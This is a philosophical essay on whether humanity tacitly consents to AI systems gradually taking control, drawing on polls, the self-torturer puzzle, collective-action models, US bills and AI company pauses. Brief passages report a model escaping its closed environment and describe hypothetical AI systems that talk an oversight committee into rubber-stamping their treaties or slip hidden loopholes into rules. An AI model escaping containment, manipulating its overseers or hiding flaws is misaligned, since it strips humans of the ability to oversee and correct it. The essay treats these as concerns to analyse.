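CBS News reports that very few people want to stop AI completely, because people hope for medical breakthroughs and think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Most also want it to slow down. These wishes may be incompatible, and the poll does not show which one people would give up. Similarly, just under two thirds of adults in the Future of Life Institute poll supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, but they did not have to give anything up to say so.

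Ipsos (2026) reports that a strong majority of people around the world use AI tools even though they don't always trust them, and suggests that fear of missing out is a likely reason. People don't always trust the newspapers or weather forecasts they use either, so the finding is less striking than it sounds. Someone can sensibly use a tool she only partly trusts if she checks what it produces.

### How many people actively object

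If tacit consent is the absence of active dissent, as Cíbik proposes, what people do about their worries matters more than what they tell pollsters. More than 100,000 people have signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence. That is a large number for a petition about a technology that does not yet exist, but only about one in 80,000 of the world's people. Signing a petition also takes much less effort than marching, and protests as large, relative to population, as those in Slovakia would need nearly 7 million Americans.

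Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, is far more common. In the two surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Most respondents took both surveys, so a different sample does not fully explain the change. The Los Angeles Times reported that data centres had become prominent in major political races before the November elections. If residents turn up at planning meetings and vote against candidates who support construction, they are actively dissenting and may be able to slow the spread of AI.

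People who oppose data centres may not be objecting to supersession, though. Data centres can use a lot of electricity and water, and people opposed noisy or ugly buildings long before they worried about AI. In the spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a bad effect on household utility bills. Someone who opposes a data centre for that reason might not object to AI running the world from data centres elsewhere.

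Everyone else's silence is just as ambiguous. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection of expert essays, *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, the entrepreneur Rosalie Day predicts that most people will respond to AI with "a despondent shrug" and that later generations may accept displacement as their lot. This is one person's forecast, but the silence it describes would count as consent under a definition that treats a lack of protest as consent. Otsuka called this kind of silence resignation and wanted better evidence before treating it as agreement.

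### A study that could separate use from acceptance

Researchers could learn more by combining the method of the social media experiment with a direct test of silence. Suppose they recruited the staff of a hundred insurance offices, some of which require AI and some of which leave it to the individual. The study would have four parts:

1. Each worker says how much money she would want to give up her AI assistant for a month, first alone and then together with the whole office. The researchers carry out some of these trades, so that the answers have consequences.
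2. Each worker ranks three ways of handling claims. In one there is no AI, in another AI helps but people make the final decisions and can remove it, and in the last AI makes the final decisions and people cannot overrule it.
3. Before the ranking, workers in half of the offices read a plain account of gradual disempowerment, including how ordinary purchases could contribute to it.
4. The researchers propose a year's trial in which AI makes the final decision on each worker's own insurance claims. Half of the workers will join unless they object by a stated date, which takes one click and has no penalty. The other half will join only if they say yes.

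If workers who would want a lot of money to give up their assistants mostly ranked human decision-making first, their use of AI would be poor evidence that they accept AI control. If reading about gradual disempowerment changed their rankings but not their use of AI, they would be behaving like the parents who kept paying for AI while wanting to ban it. If informed workers instead ranked AI control first, the defender would have much better evidence than a count of subscriptions.

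The last part would show how closely silence matches what people say when asked. If 80% joined by not objecting and 75% by saying yes, silence would be a fairly good guide. If only 20% joined by saying yes, many of the silent workers had probably not read the notice or not thought about it. Those who had read and understood it would still have consented to the trial under Simmons's test.

Even this study would leave out irreversibility, the feature of supersession that worries people most. The researchers would have to let every worker go back to human decisions at the end of the year, so they could find out only whether people accept AI control temporarily.

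## Whether consent to each step adds up to consent to the outcome

Suppose everyone who adopts AI understands what they are getting and freely agrees to it. The claims handler consents to her AI assistant, her managers consent to the agents that do her department's work, and the minister consents to software that reads insurers' filings. A defender of tacit consent still has to explain how these separate agreements could add up to agreeing that AI systems should take control. Locke made the same leap when he argued that people who accepted coins had agreed to unequal landholdings. The leap is easiest to examine in the case of one person, whose choices nobody else can disrupt.

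### A dial that only goes up

*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes an imaginary man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0, which is off, to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so the money always seems worth taking. At 1,000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to have the device switched off.

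His preferences run in a circle. If ≻ means "he prefers this to", then

0 ≻ 1000 ≻ 999 ≻ … ≻ 1 ≻ 0.

Quinn wrote of the man's predicament that "most of us are like him in one way or another" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, 2013).

The man probably did consent to ending up at 1,000. He knew the terms, and nobody forced him. At the start of each week he could try any setting before the dial went back to its old position, so he could find out exactly what 1,000 felt like. When he moved from 999 to 1,000, he agreed to be at 1,000. He would never have chosen 1,000 over 0, but people can consent to things that are bad for them.

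White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, also supports the defender. Quinn's solution was that the man should decide in advance where to stop and keep to his plan. White objects that a man who drifts to 1,000 without ever making a plan has also gone wrong, though he has broken no plan. According to White, the man should take another step only if it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the outset. Suppose he prefers 300 to every lower setting, but prefers some lower setting to anything above 300. He should then stop at 300, whether or not he thought about it beforehand. Since he could see from the start that some ways of carrying on would be crazy, he is responsible for every step he took from 0 upwards, not just the latest one.

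White also describes someone who promises to pick up milk on the way home, goes to the pub instead, and finds that the nearest shop has closed. Having to walk further would normally excuse breaking such a minor promise, but not for someone who caused the inconvenience. The ministry might be in the same position if it knowingly let its examiners retire without replacing them. It could hardly excuse its reliance on AI by pointing out that it had no examiners.

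Still, the man with the dial has advantages over the minister. He can try the end state and come back, whereas no minister can briefly try a world run by AI. He also knows how many steps there are. White's rule applies only to people who know enough at the outset to plan, and only if nothing important happens that they could not have foreseen. Few ministers who bought software to read filings could have predicted what the tenth update would do.

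White explains what people have to answer for, not what rights they give to others. Like the woman who took a short cut through a dangerous park, the minister may deserve some blame without having given anyone permission.

Groups can make the same mistake as the man, even when their members agree. *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) argues that a unified collective could ruin itself by acting on informed and understandable preferences if each step did negligible harm. So even a world government with no rivals could hand control to AI through a series of individually sensible contracts. White's approach suggests the precaution of comparing each new arrangement with the original one as well as with last year's.

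### Two prescriptions

Suppose a man with a heart condition agrees to take a blood thinner, and a month later agrees to take a painkiller that another doctor offers him for his knee. Each drug would be safe for him by itself, but together they cause internal bleeding. He knows he is taking both, but nobody has told him that the combination is dangerous, and he has not agreed to that danger.

O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, explains that people consent to a proposal under some description of it, and their consent does not automatically extend to what the proposal logically implies or causes. Oedipus agreed to marry Jocasta but not to marry his mother, although she was the same woman. Similarly, the minister may agree to "software that suggests rules" without agreeing to "the end of human rule-making", even if the first leads to the second.

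This still allows that a patient who agrees to an operation consents to the scar, since her surgeon presumably told her about it. O'Neill accepts that people give free and informed consent to rather little, and concludes that consent cannot justify much. O'Neill also thinks tacit consent cannot make up for this, because it might then cover everything that people do not actively oppose.

AI systems could interact much as the two drugs do. Human claims handlers at the insurers might notice that the ministry's AI system has written a bad rule, and human examiners at the ministry might notice that the insurers' AI agents are cheating customers. Either side could reasonably automate if the other kept its staff. If both automate, there may be nobody left who understands insurance well enough to notice either problem.

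A defender of tacit consent could compare the public warnings about AI to the leaflet in a box of tablets, which patients ought to read, but the comparison is only partly fair. A leaflet lists the drugs that a patient should not combine, and a pharmacist who has both prescriptions can spot the danger. The warnings about AI do not list which contracts would be harmful together, and no office keeps a record of everything that firms and governments have handed over to AI.

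### The railway to Ithaca

Many people, each choosing sensibly, can together bring about a result that none of them would have chosen. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 article. His example, retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), was the passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, but they ran in all weather. People went by car, bus or plane when they could and took the train when they had to. The railway could not cover its costs, and in May 1959 it closed the line, to the dismay of its passengers.

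Every traveller who took the bus on a sunny day assumed that the train would still be running in the next snowstorm. The choice made sense only on that assumption, but together such choices led to the trains being withdrawn. Kahn pointed out that consumers who each choose something would not necessarily have voted for the combined result. He suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledges would have exceeded what residents actually spent on fares, the closure did not reflect what they wanted.

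Kahn thought he would have pledged more, but he said so after the railway had closed, when he no longer had to pay. The experiment in which students would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok is better evidence that what people buy can differ from what they would vote for, because real money was at stake. Kahn's example also does not show that the closure was illegitimate, because the company did not need its passengers' permission to close a line that lost money. But if AI systems need people's consent to govern, it matters a great deal that people never voted for them to do so.

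### A hundred adopters

A simple example shows how small costs can add up. A hundred people live in a town, and each can adopt an AI system or not. Anyone who adopts gains 3 units of benefit, but each adoption costs everyone in the town 0.05, including the adopter. The cost might represent a slight loss of influence over how the town is run. If n people adopt, each adopter ends up with

3 − 0.05n,

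and everyone else ends up with

−0.05n.

A person who adopts gains 3 and loses only 0.05 as a result, which leaves her 2.95 better off than if she had refused, whatever the others do.

| Number who adopt | Each adopter's result | Each non-adopter's result | Total for the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | +2 | −1 | −40 |
| 40 | +1 | −2 | −80 |
| 60 | 0 | −3 | −120 |
| 80 | −1 | −4 | −160 |
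| 100 | −2 | – | −200 |

If everyone adopts, each person ends up 2 units worse off than if nobody had. The two insurers that both automated and earned less faced the same problem, but each could see how its only rival was harming it. Here the harm from any one neighbour is too small to notice. Until the sixtieth person adopts, adopters are still better off than they were at the start, so for a long time they would judge from their own experience that things were going well.

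Each resident has validly consented to her own adoption and to the 0.05 units of harm it does her. But the other 99 adoptions do her 4.95 units of harm, and nobody asked her about those. By agreeing to their own adoptions, residents consented to only 5 of the town's 500 units of harm. A defender could reply that people constantly impose small harms on one another without asking, for example by driving to work or bidding for a house. Nozick would add that nobody has a right to be spared such harms. That may well excuse each adopter, but residents who aren't entitled to complain about a harm still haven't agreed to it.

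### Erosion of control

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how something like this could happen with AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is mostly about rivalry between states, but one section covers what they call the "erosion of control". Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect competition to push managers into relying on AI. The systems start by writing emails and doing administrative work, and later run complex projects, whole departments and supply chains too large for any human to manage. Once AI determines how fast work moves, people need more AI to keep up.

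After a while, people can no longer stop using AI systems, because essential services depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense disruption. A government also couldn't remove AI from its military without leaving the country vulnerable. People lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money.

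This account combines the dial that only goes up with the town where residents always gain by adopting. But the town's residents gain the same 2.95 from adopting at every stage, whereas in the erosion of control, refusing becomes more and more damaging. The first firm to use AI for its emails could easily have done without it, but a firm that replaces its last human managers may be choosing between that and bankruptcy. The assumption that every step is valid consent therefore becomes less realistic as the process goes on, and the last steps matter most.

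Hendrycks and colleagues describe a plausible process, but they do not measure how far it has gone or how large an advantage a firm gains by removing human managers. If customers would pay more to deal with people, or if AI managers made expensive mistakes, firms might stop replacing managers well before people lost control. Their account therefore shows only that people could lose control without agreeing to it.

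### People who can see it coming

The defender's best reply is that people who foresee the result and carry on have accepted it. This is convincing when one person controls the outcome. For example, if a man has felt setting 1,000 and could stop at 300 but continues to 1,000, he cannot claim that the outcome simply happened to him.

Suppose the hundred residents have perfect foresight, so that each knows the payoffs in the table and knows that all the others will adopt. If she adopts too, she ends up at −2. If she refuses, she ends up at −4.95 and her neighbours at −1.95, so she adopts. As with the two insurers, her choice shows only that she would rather lose 2 than lose 4.95, not that she accepts a town in which everyone has adopted. White's rule gives the same answer, because no plan open to her alone would have been better.

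*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm, and the firms foresee this. But a firm that automates keeps everything it saves on wages, while most of the lost spending comes out of its rivals' sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group, and "foresight alone cannot prevent the race". In the model, retraining workers or giving them shares in the firms reduces the problem, but only a tax equal to the harm each firm would otherwise ignore removes it. In the town, the tax would be 4.95, the harm an adopter does to her neighbours. It would turn her gain of 2.95 into a loss of 2, so nobody would adopt. The model is about consumer spending, not control, and it assumes that firms think only of profit, but it shows that people can foresee a bad result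 and still bring it about.

Residents who mind the outcome might still fail to organise against it because organising is difficult. The defender could answer that they should refuse together, and that if they don't bother to organise, they must not mind very much. Together they could certainly change the result. Suppose everyone is about to adopt and some of them agree to refuse instead. Each member of the group gives up 3 units and saves 0.05 for each person in the group, so refusing is worthwhile only if the group has more than 60 members. With 61, each ends up at −1.95 instead of −2, while the 39 who adopt anyway end up at +1.05. Any member would do better by breaking the agreement, which makes it hard to organise.

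The reply would be much stronger if the town had a council that could easily enforce a ban. If everyone knew this and anyone could propose a ban, but for years nobody did, it would be reasonable to think that the residents accepted the result.

Adopters may share some responsibility even if they have not consented. Katz, in an article on complicity in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when so many others are buying that it makes no difference to the outcome. But Katz finds it hard to see a purchase as joining in a group action. If Katz is right, the claims handler may be contributing to the loss of human control when she pays for her AI assistant, but she has not joined a group effort to bring it about.

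### People who never adopt

Some people take no steps at all, like the retired farmer who has never used a chatbot. If 99 people in the town adopt and he does not, he ends up the worst off of all, at −4.95. He has gained nothing from AI and agreed to nothing, so the defender has to show that other people's consent can bind him.

Simmons accepts that one person can consent on behalf of another, but only if the other has authorised it. He uses this to reject the idea that a state's founders could bind its later citizens through an original contract. Likewise, the farmer has not authorised the claims handler to accept anything for him.

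The idea that a majority can decide for everyone is more promising, but it requires everyone to have agreed beforehand to accept the majority's choice. Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau all let the majority choose a government, but on Simmons's most generous reading, that choice bound only the founders, who had all made such an agreement. Later generations had to consent for themselves. Without a similar agreement about AI, adoption by 99 people out of a hundred would not bind the last person.

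These philosophers then needed every later citizen to consent, and Simmons thinks they counted residence as consent because all citizens live in the country. But people also live under tyrannies, so residence would make every government legitimate. A defender of tacit consent to AI could make the same mistake by defining adoption too broadly. The farmer buys bread from a shop that orders its stock with AI, and his bank uses AI to check for fraud. If that counts as adopting AI, nobody can avoid it, and his "consent" would legitimize a cruel AI government as much as a kind one.

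The defender may object that this gives the farmer a veto over the whole human race. Simmons finds it implausible that one citizen's refusal to consent should make a government illegitimate for everyone. He mentions that a government could instead be legitimate for some citizens and not for others, a solution that, as far as he knows, the classic consent theorists never tried. AI systems might then have authority over those who had accepted it, while the farmer kept his right to a human official. But, as with the government that wrote to every adult, this would work only where people can be treated separately.

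Adopters could also try to compensate people like him, as the dominant firm does in Nozick's account of the state. In the town they could never do so fully, because each adoption gives the adopter 2.95 and takes a total of 4.95 from the other 99 people. If AI did more good than harm overall, the adopters could compensate everyone in full. The farmer might then have little to complain about, but compensating him for a loss would not mean he had agreed to it.

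Finally, the farmer may have voted, and voters authorise a government to make many decisions for them, including which software to buy. A minister can therefore commit the farmer to paying for an AI system through his taxes. But an agent has authority only over the matters he was appointed to handle. A woman who lets a friend manage her finances has not let him choose her husband. Similarly, voters who authorise a minister to buy software have not authorised him to give up human control.

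### When the steps would add up

These cases suggest when consent to a series of steps would amount to consent to the outcome:

1. Before they take the steps, people know roughly what the steps add up to, and know that taking them counts as accepting it.
2. They learn this while they can still stop at an acceptable point.
3. Refusing would make a real difference, either by preventing the outcome or by exempting the person who refuses.
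4. Nothing important happens along the way that they could not have foreseen.
5. Everyone who will live under the outcome has taken the steps, or has authorised someone else to take them.

The consent to each step must also be valid in its own right. The man with the dial could meet all these conditions if the terms of his agreement were clear enough. The patient fails because he did not know what his two prescriptions added up to, and the farmer fails because he never took a step. The hundred residents could know everything and still fail, because none of them could change the result or escape it by refusing.

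A small group could meet the conditions for consenting to an outcome step by step. Suppose thirty partners own an accountancy firm and consider letting an AI system run it. They agree in writing that they will hand over one of the firm's ten departments each year, and that the system will manage the whole firm permanently after the last handover. Any partner can stop the next handover by objecting, and they meet every January to review what has changed. If nobody objects in ten years, all thirty have consented to the result, although they never decided it at a single meeting. They have consented only for themselves, and their clients and staff can still go to another firm.

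## Whether there are points at which humanity could still decide

The thirty partners in the accountancy firm can stop the handover to AI at any January meeting. Humanity has no equivalent meeting, but there may still be decision points, occasions on which identifiable people could knowingly accept or refuse an outcome. They could then agree or refuse on behalf of anyone who had authorised them. Much of the argument about consent rests on the assumption that nobody will ever face such a choice. If that assumption is right, it makes little sense to ask whether people agreed, and it is harder to blame anyone for the result.

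### The view that technology follows its own course

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity has no real choice to make. They write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because physics limits what works and economic incentives push people towards it. They compare humanity to a stream that flows to the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

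Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern method of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Separate societies also develop similar technology and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a professional army, although their civilisation had developed apart from Europe's for more than 10,000 years.

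Barnett and colleagues conclude that AI systems will replace human workers completely. A cleaner with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think that a country that refused such machines would soon fall far behind, and that the only choice left is whether to speed up the replacement or wait for others to do it. They would speed it up because they expect it to bring great wealth and longer lives.

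If they are right and people come to believe it, the argument for tacit consent fails Hume's test. Critics of supersession would also lose an argument, since they could hardly complain about the lack of a decision that was impossible to make.

But the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Two men invented the telephone at once, which suggests that it would have arrived without Bell, but not who would run it. Private companies ran most American telephones, whereas the British Post Office took over nearly all of Britain's in 1912. Similarly, even if AI that can do every job is coming, governments might still choose whether to let it write their laws. The essay is about jobs and doesn't discuss who should make laws, though its prediction that machines will do jobs better presumably covers a minister's job.

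Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that this determinism leaves out the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Humanity is not currently a well-coordinated agent, but he thinks it is becoming more of one, and that a civilisation that acted intentionally could choose among the available technologies. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, also thinks people can steer development towards some technologies and away from others. Kulveit describes something that might happen, so past attempts to stop a technology are better evidence.

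### Technologies that people halted or limited

Barnett and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say Americans could nearly give up nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job for about the same price. Nuclear weapons have no substitute like that, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but point out that clones would take decades to give any country an advantage, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

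The cloning case at least involved clear decisions. Scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, and in 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34. The legislators and diplomats knew what they were refusing, but they gave up very little by refusing it. Hardly anyone wanted a cloned child, and the method was so unreliable that Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. By contrast, AI already saves the claims handler an hour a day, and her employer would notice if it disappeared.

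In 1974, Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe. Researchers wanted to do this work, but they largely complied. The following February, well over a hundred people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at local universities for several months. A board of residents studied the issue and recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

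This case is closer to AI, because biologists paused their own promising research over a danger they could not yet measure, and ordinary residents then had a say. There are still large differences. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, which a government could withdraw, and no industry yet relied on the technique. The biologists also postponed the work but did not renounce it, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by altered bacteria. This history shows that a delay can give people time to decide how to use a technology. It doesn't refute Barnett and colleagues, who accept that people can delay or regulate a powerful technology.

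The essay's examples are less one-sided than it suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to, often because an ally promised to protect them. The essay also mentions the Clipper Chip, a device the American government wanted to use in the 1990s to read encrypted messages. It failed partly because encryption software spread, but also because companies and civil liberties groups fought it.

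None of these cases matches AI closely. A uranium plant is much easier to find than a copy of a program, and no previous technology had the potential to do nearly every job. These cases make it implausible that people never have a choice, but they give little reason to expect that refusing AI would be easy.

### Acts that a slow handoff would need

Bentham's Bulldog expects even a slow handoff to require specific decisions, such as giving AI systems control of the legal system. Before that, AI systems might do a large share of the work, contribute to culture and behave much like conscious beings while humans were still in charge. In another version, rival groups, each convinced of its own moral views, agree to let AI systems decide the future because each expects the systems to agree with it.

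Such a deal would clearly be a decision point. Changes in the law are less clearly so. In the story of the sixty lawful years, the legislature votes in the twentieth year to let AI systems own property. Its members are identifiable and could vote no. But they would probably be discussing tax, and who pays when an AI system breaks a contract. Unless somebody told them that the change might eventually leave humans with 7% of the world's wealth, they would treat the vote as a question of company law.

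AI systems could also gain control without any new legal powers. Suppose an overworked judge starts signing judgments that an AI system has drafted, and reads them less closely each year. No legislature has given the system control of her court, and she still has the legal authority to decide. Bentham's Bulldog is therefore right about AI systems that hold power in their own name, but people might keep every office while AI systems make the decisions.

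Some of the decisions might also be made much earlier, by very few people. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI companies and governments to ensure in advance that AI systems are virtuous and morally reflective, so that any handoff is to such systems. The people who trained them would then be choosing the character of possible future rulers, perhaps years before anyone debated whether those systems should rule.

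### Letting AI systems decide and having to trust them

The case of the judge fits a distinction that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) between handing off decisions and handing off trust. People hand off decisions when they let AI systems decide, or when a human remains formally involved but in practice does whatever the AI recommends. People hand off trust when AI systems could seriously harm them if the systems chose to, so they have to rely on the systems not to do so.

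Both can happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI system write most of his code has to trust it, because it could hide a security flaw that he would never notice. If he also stops choosing how the program is organised and accepts nearly every suggestion, he has handed off decisions as well. Kokotajlo gives a large-scale example, an imaginary 2028 in which an American AI system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee has the power to object. Whenever it did so in the past, the system patiently explained why the objection was mistaken and the members changed their minds, so now they simply approve.

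The committee could in principle refuse the treaty, so it still has a kind of decision point, but a handoff of trust may not. Suppose an update enables the ministry's software to write rules with hidden loopholes that no examiner would find. From that day the ministry has to trust the software, though no official has done anything different. A reader told Kokotajlo that it seemed unlikely anyone would ever make a decision that felt like handing off trust. A company's employees could destroy the company if they all chose to, the reader said, but it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed trust over to them. Kokotajlo liked the analogy, and it left him dissatisfied with his own terms.

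People who want to decide whether to trust an AI system probably have to do so before it exists or before anyone connects it to something important. Kokotajlo expects, though not confidently, that most of the powerful people in charge of AI programmes will hand off trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after doing so mostly slows things down. If that happened, officials would still be signing documents after they had lost the power to protect themselves, and their signatures would be poor evidence that humans were in control.

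He also wants decision-makers to track whether and when they are handing off to AI, and expects the subject to become a heated political issue. That would help meet the knowledge condition for consent, because a minister who had to say publicly whether a contract handed decisions to AI could not easily claim later that the question had never come up.

### Bills and laws in late 2026

American legislators are considering several measures on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress at the start of December. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a more drastic one, and *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) covers a bill on shutting systems down, among others. Three states also have laws on the most advanced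 models.

| Measure | What someone would decide | Does it raise supersession? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Congress would decide whether to ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could disempower humanity | Yes, if one powerful system could cause it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Officials would decide whether models are safe enough, how fast capabilities may grow and how much human oversight developers must keep | In part |
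| MONITOR Act (bill) | Officials would approve or refuse each advanced model before release | No |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (bill) | Officials could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies would have to keep ways of shutting their systems down | No, but it would help people to refuse later |
| Laws in California (in force), New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Companies decide how to manage severe risks and publish their plans | No |

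Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It comes closest to putting the question of supersession before legislators, because its definition of superintelligence mentions the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department writes safety rules, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

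Even a vote on this bill would not fully settle whether humanity consents to being superseded. If Congress passed the ban, it would have refused to allow a single system powerful enough to take over, but the definition might not cover thousands of weaker systems that together left people with little influence. A vote against the ban would not be agreement to supersession, because some members might think the penalties too harsh, and others might worry about China or not believe that AI could ever take control.

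President Trump seems to hold the last view. WLRN reports that he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Later that month he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he was apparently unaware that the word has a specific meaning, and had ordered officials to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because it sounded better. A president who thinks AI rule is a hoax has not agreed to it, even though someone could quote this speech as American consent to machines more capable than people.

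According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight". The centre could in effect ban AI research that runs without people, so officials would have to decide how much of the work of building AI to leave to AI. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt development, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Only one Republican supports the draft.

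Most of these measures cover the companies that build advanced AI, whereas gradual disempowerment happens largely among the firms and governments that use it. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that under the original FRONTIER Act, companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements. This makes sense if the danger is one rogue model. But the insurance company could replace its whole staff, and the ministry could replace its examiners, without them or their suppliers breaking such a law.

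The same is true of the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that companies should adopt and publish safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of their most advanced models. The public can read these plans and complain about them, but is not asked to approve them. States do give people more places to press for stricter rules. A federal draft in June would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

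Congress also tends to divide up the subject. According to Saxena, that 269-page June draft was split into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. One committee could consider research funding while another considered safety. This is an ordinary way to pass laws, but it lowers the chance that any group of legislators will discuss where all the changes together might lead.

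### Pauses by AI companies

AI companies have made clearer decisions than Congress. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it was preparing to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

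These pauses count against the strongest form of determinism. OpenAI gave up time in a race with rivals, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said they favoured a slower pace. Barnett and colleagues' theory does allow for a delay of a few weeks. But a company that can stop for a fortnight cannot claim that competition always dictates what it does, so its managers are at least partly responsible for starting again.

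During the pauses, OpenAI's managers asked whether their safety and security measures were keeping up with their models, and they resumed work when they were satisfied. Nobody was asked to decide whether humanity should be superseded, and outsiders had no vote. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal advisory group may review such judgements, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation oversees them. The board may be careful and well informed, but the claims handler did not choose it and cannot remove it.

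In OpenAI's end-of-November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that people must make deliberate choices about the world they want. They propose limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence may become. According to Republic World, companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, and the limits could rise as safety improved. Permission could be refused at each threshold, but whether humanity would be making the decision would depend on who judged the safeguards and whether they considered human control in general or only the safety of one model.

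According to Business Today, Altman also said that preventing a gradual handover would mean taking into account competitive pressure and both accidental and intentional transfers of control. Thresholds are better suited to preventing intentional transfers. If thousands of customers came to rely on models that had each met the standard, control might pass by accident between two thresholds without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

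### A demand for public support

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, gives the public a larger role. It calls for a ban that would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition requires the public's active support, not just its silence, so the burden of proof would no longer fall on those who object.

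The statement is short and doesn't define buy-in. A referendum would come closer to authorisation than a run of favourable polls, which would show only approval. The statement also has no legal force, so at present only people who read it and decide whether to sign face the question.

Even if both conditions were fully met, people would not have agreed to be superseded. They would have supported building superintelligence after scientists had told them humans could control it. If AI systems took over anyway, the public could say it had agreed to humans staying in control.

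### What voters agree to

Elections are the most obvious way for a large population to decide anything, and candidates now take positions on AI. Casar and Sanders said their ban should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back Congress in November 2026, and it did. It may seem that voters have now decided, and that if the new Congress lets AI spread, it does so with their consent.

In *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, Ramelet (2020) argues that we cannot infer even a weak kind of political consent from a vote. Ramelet defines this consent as a citizen's inner acceptance of the power that rulers and fellow citizens have over her. It is easier to give than consent in Simmons's sense, because it requires no act and creates no obligation to obey.

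People vote for many reasons. In the French presidential election of 2017, many voters chose Emmanuel Macron only to keep out Marine Le Pen, and some had strong doubts about him. Some people cast a protest vote for a party they don't want in power, to warn the party they usually support. In Brazil in 2018, many people said they voted for Jair Bolsonaro because they hoped for safer streets, although they condemned some of his other positions. Likewise, someone who voted for a Democrat in November to lower her medical bills may have no view on superintelligence, or may disagree with her candidate about it. Ramelet concludes that the only way to learn what voters meant is to ask them.

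A defender could reply that voters accept the procedure, and so accept whatever the winners do. The philosopher Peter Singer asked what the point of voting would be if nobody ever accepted the result. Ramelet answers that this assumes voters are consistent, when what matters is their actual attitudes. A person may also vote in an election she considers illegitimate, just to keep a dangerous candidate out. And accepting elections as a way to choose a government for a few years doesn't mean accepting that the government may give its powers away for good, which Locke thought no legislature could do.

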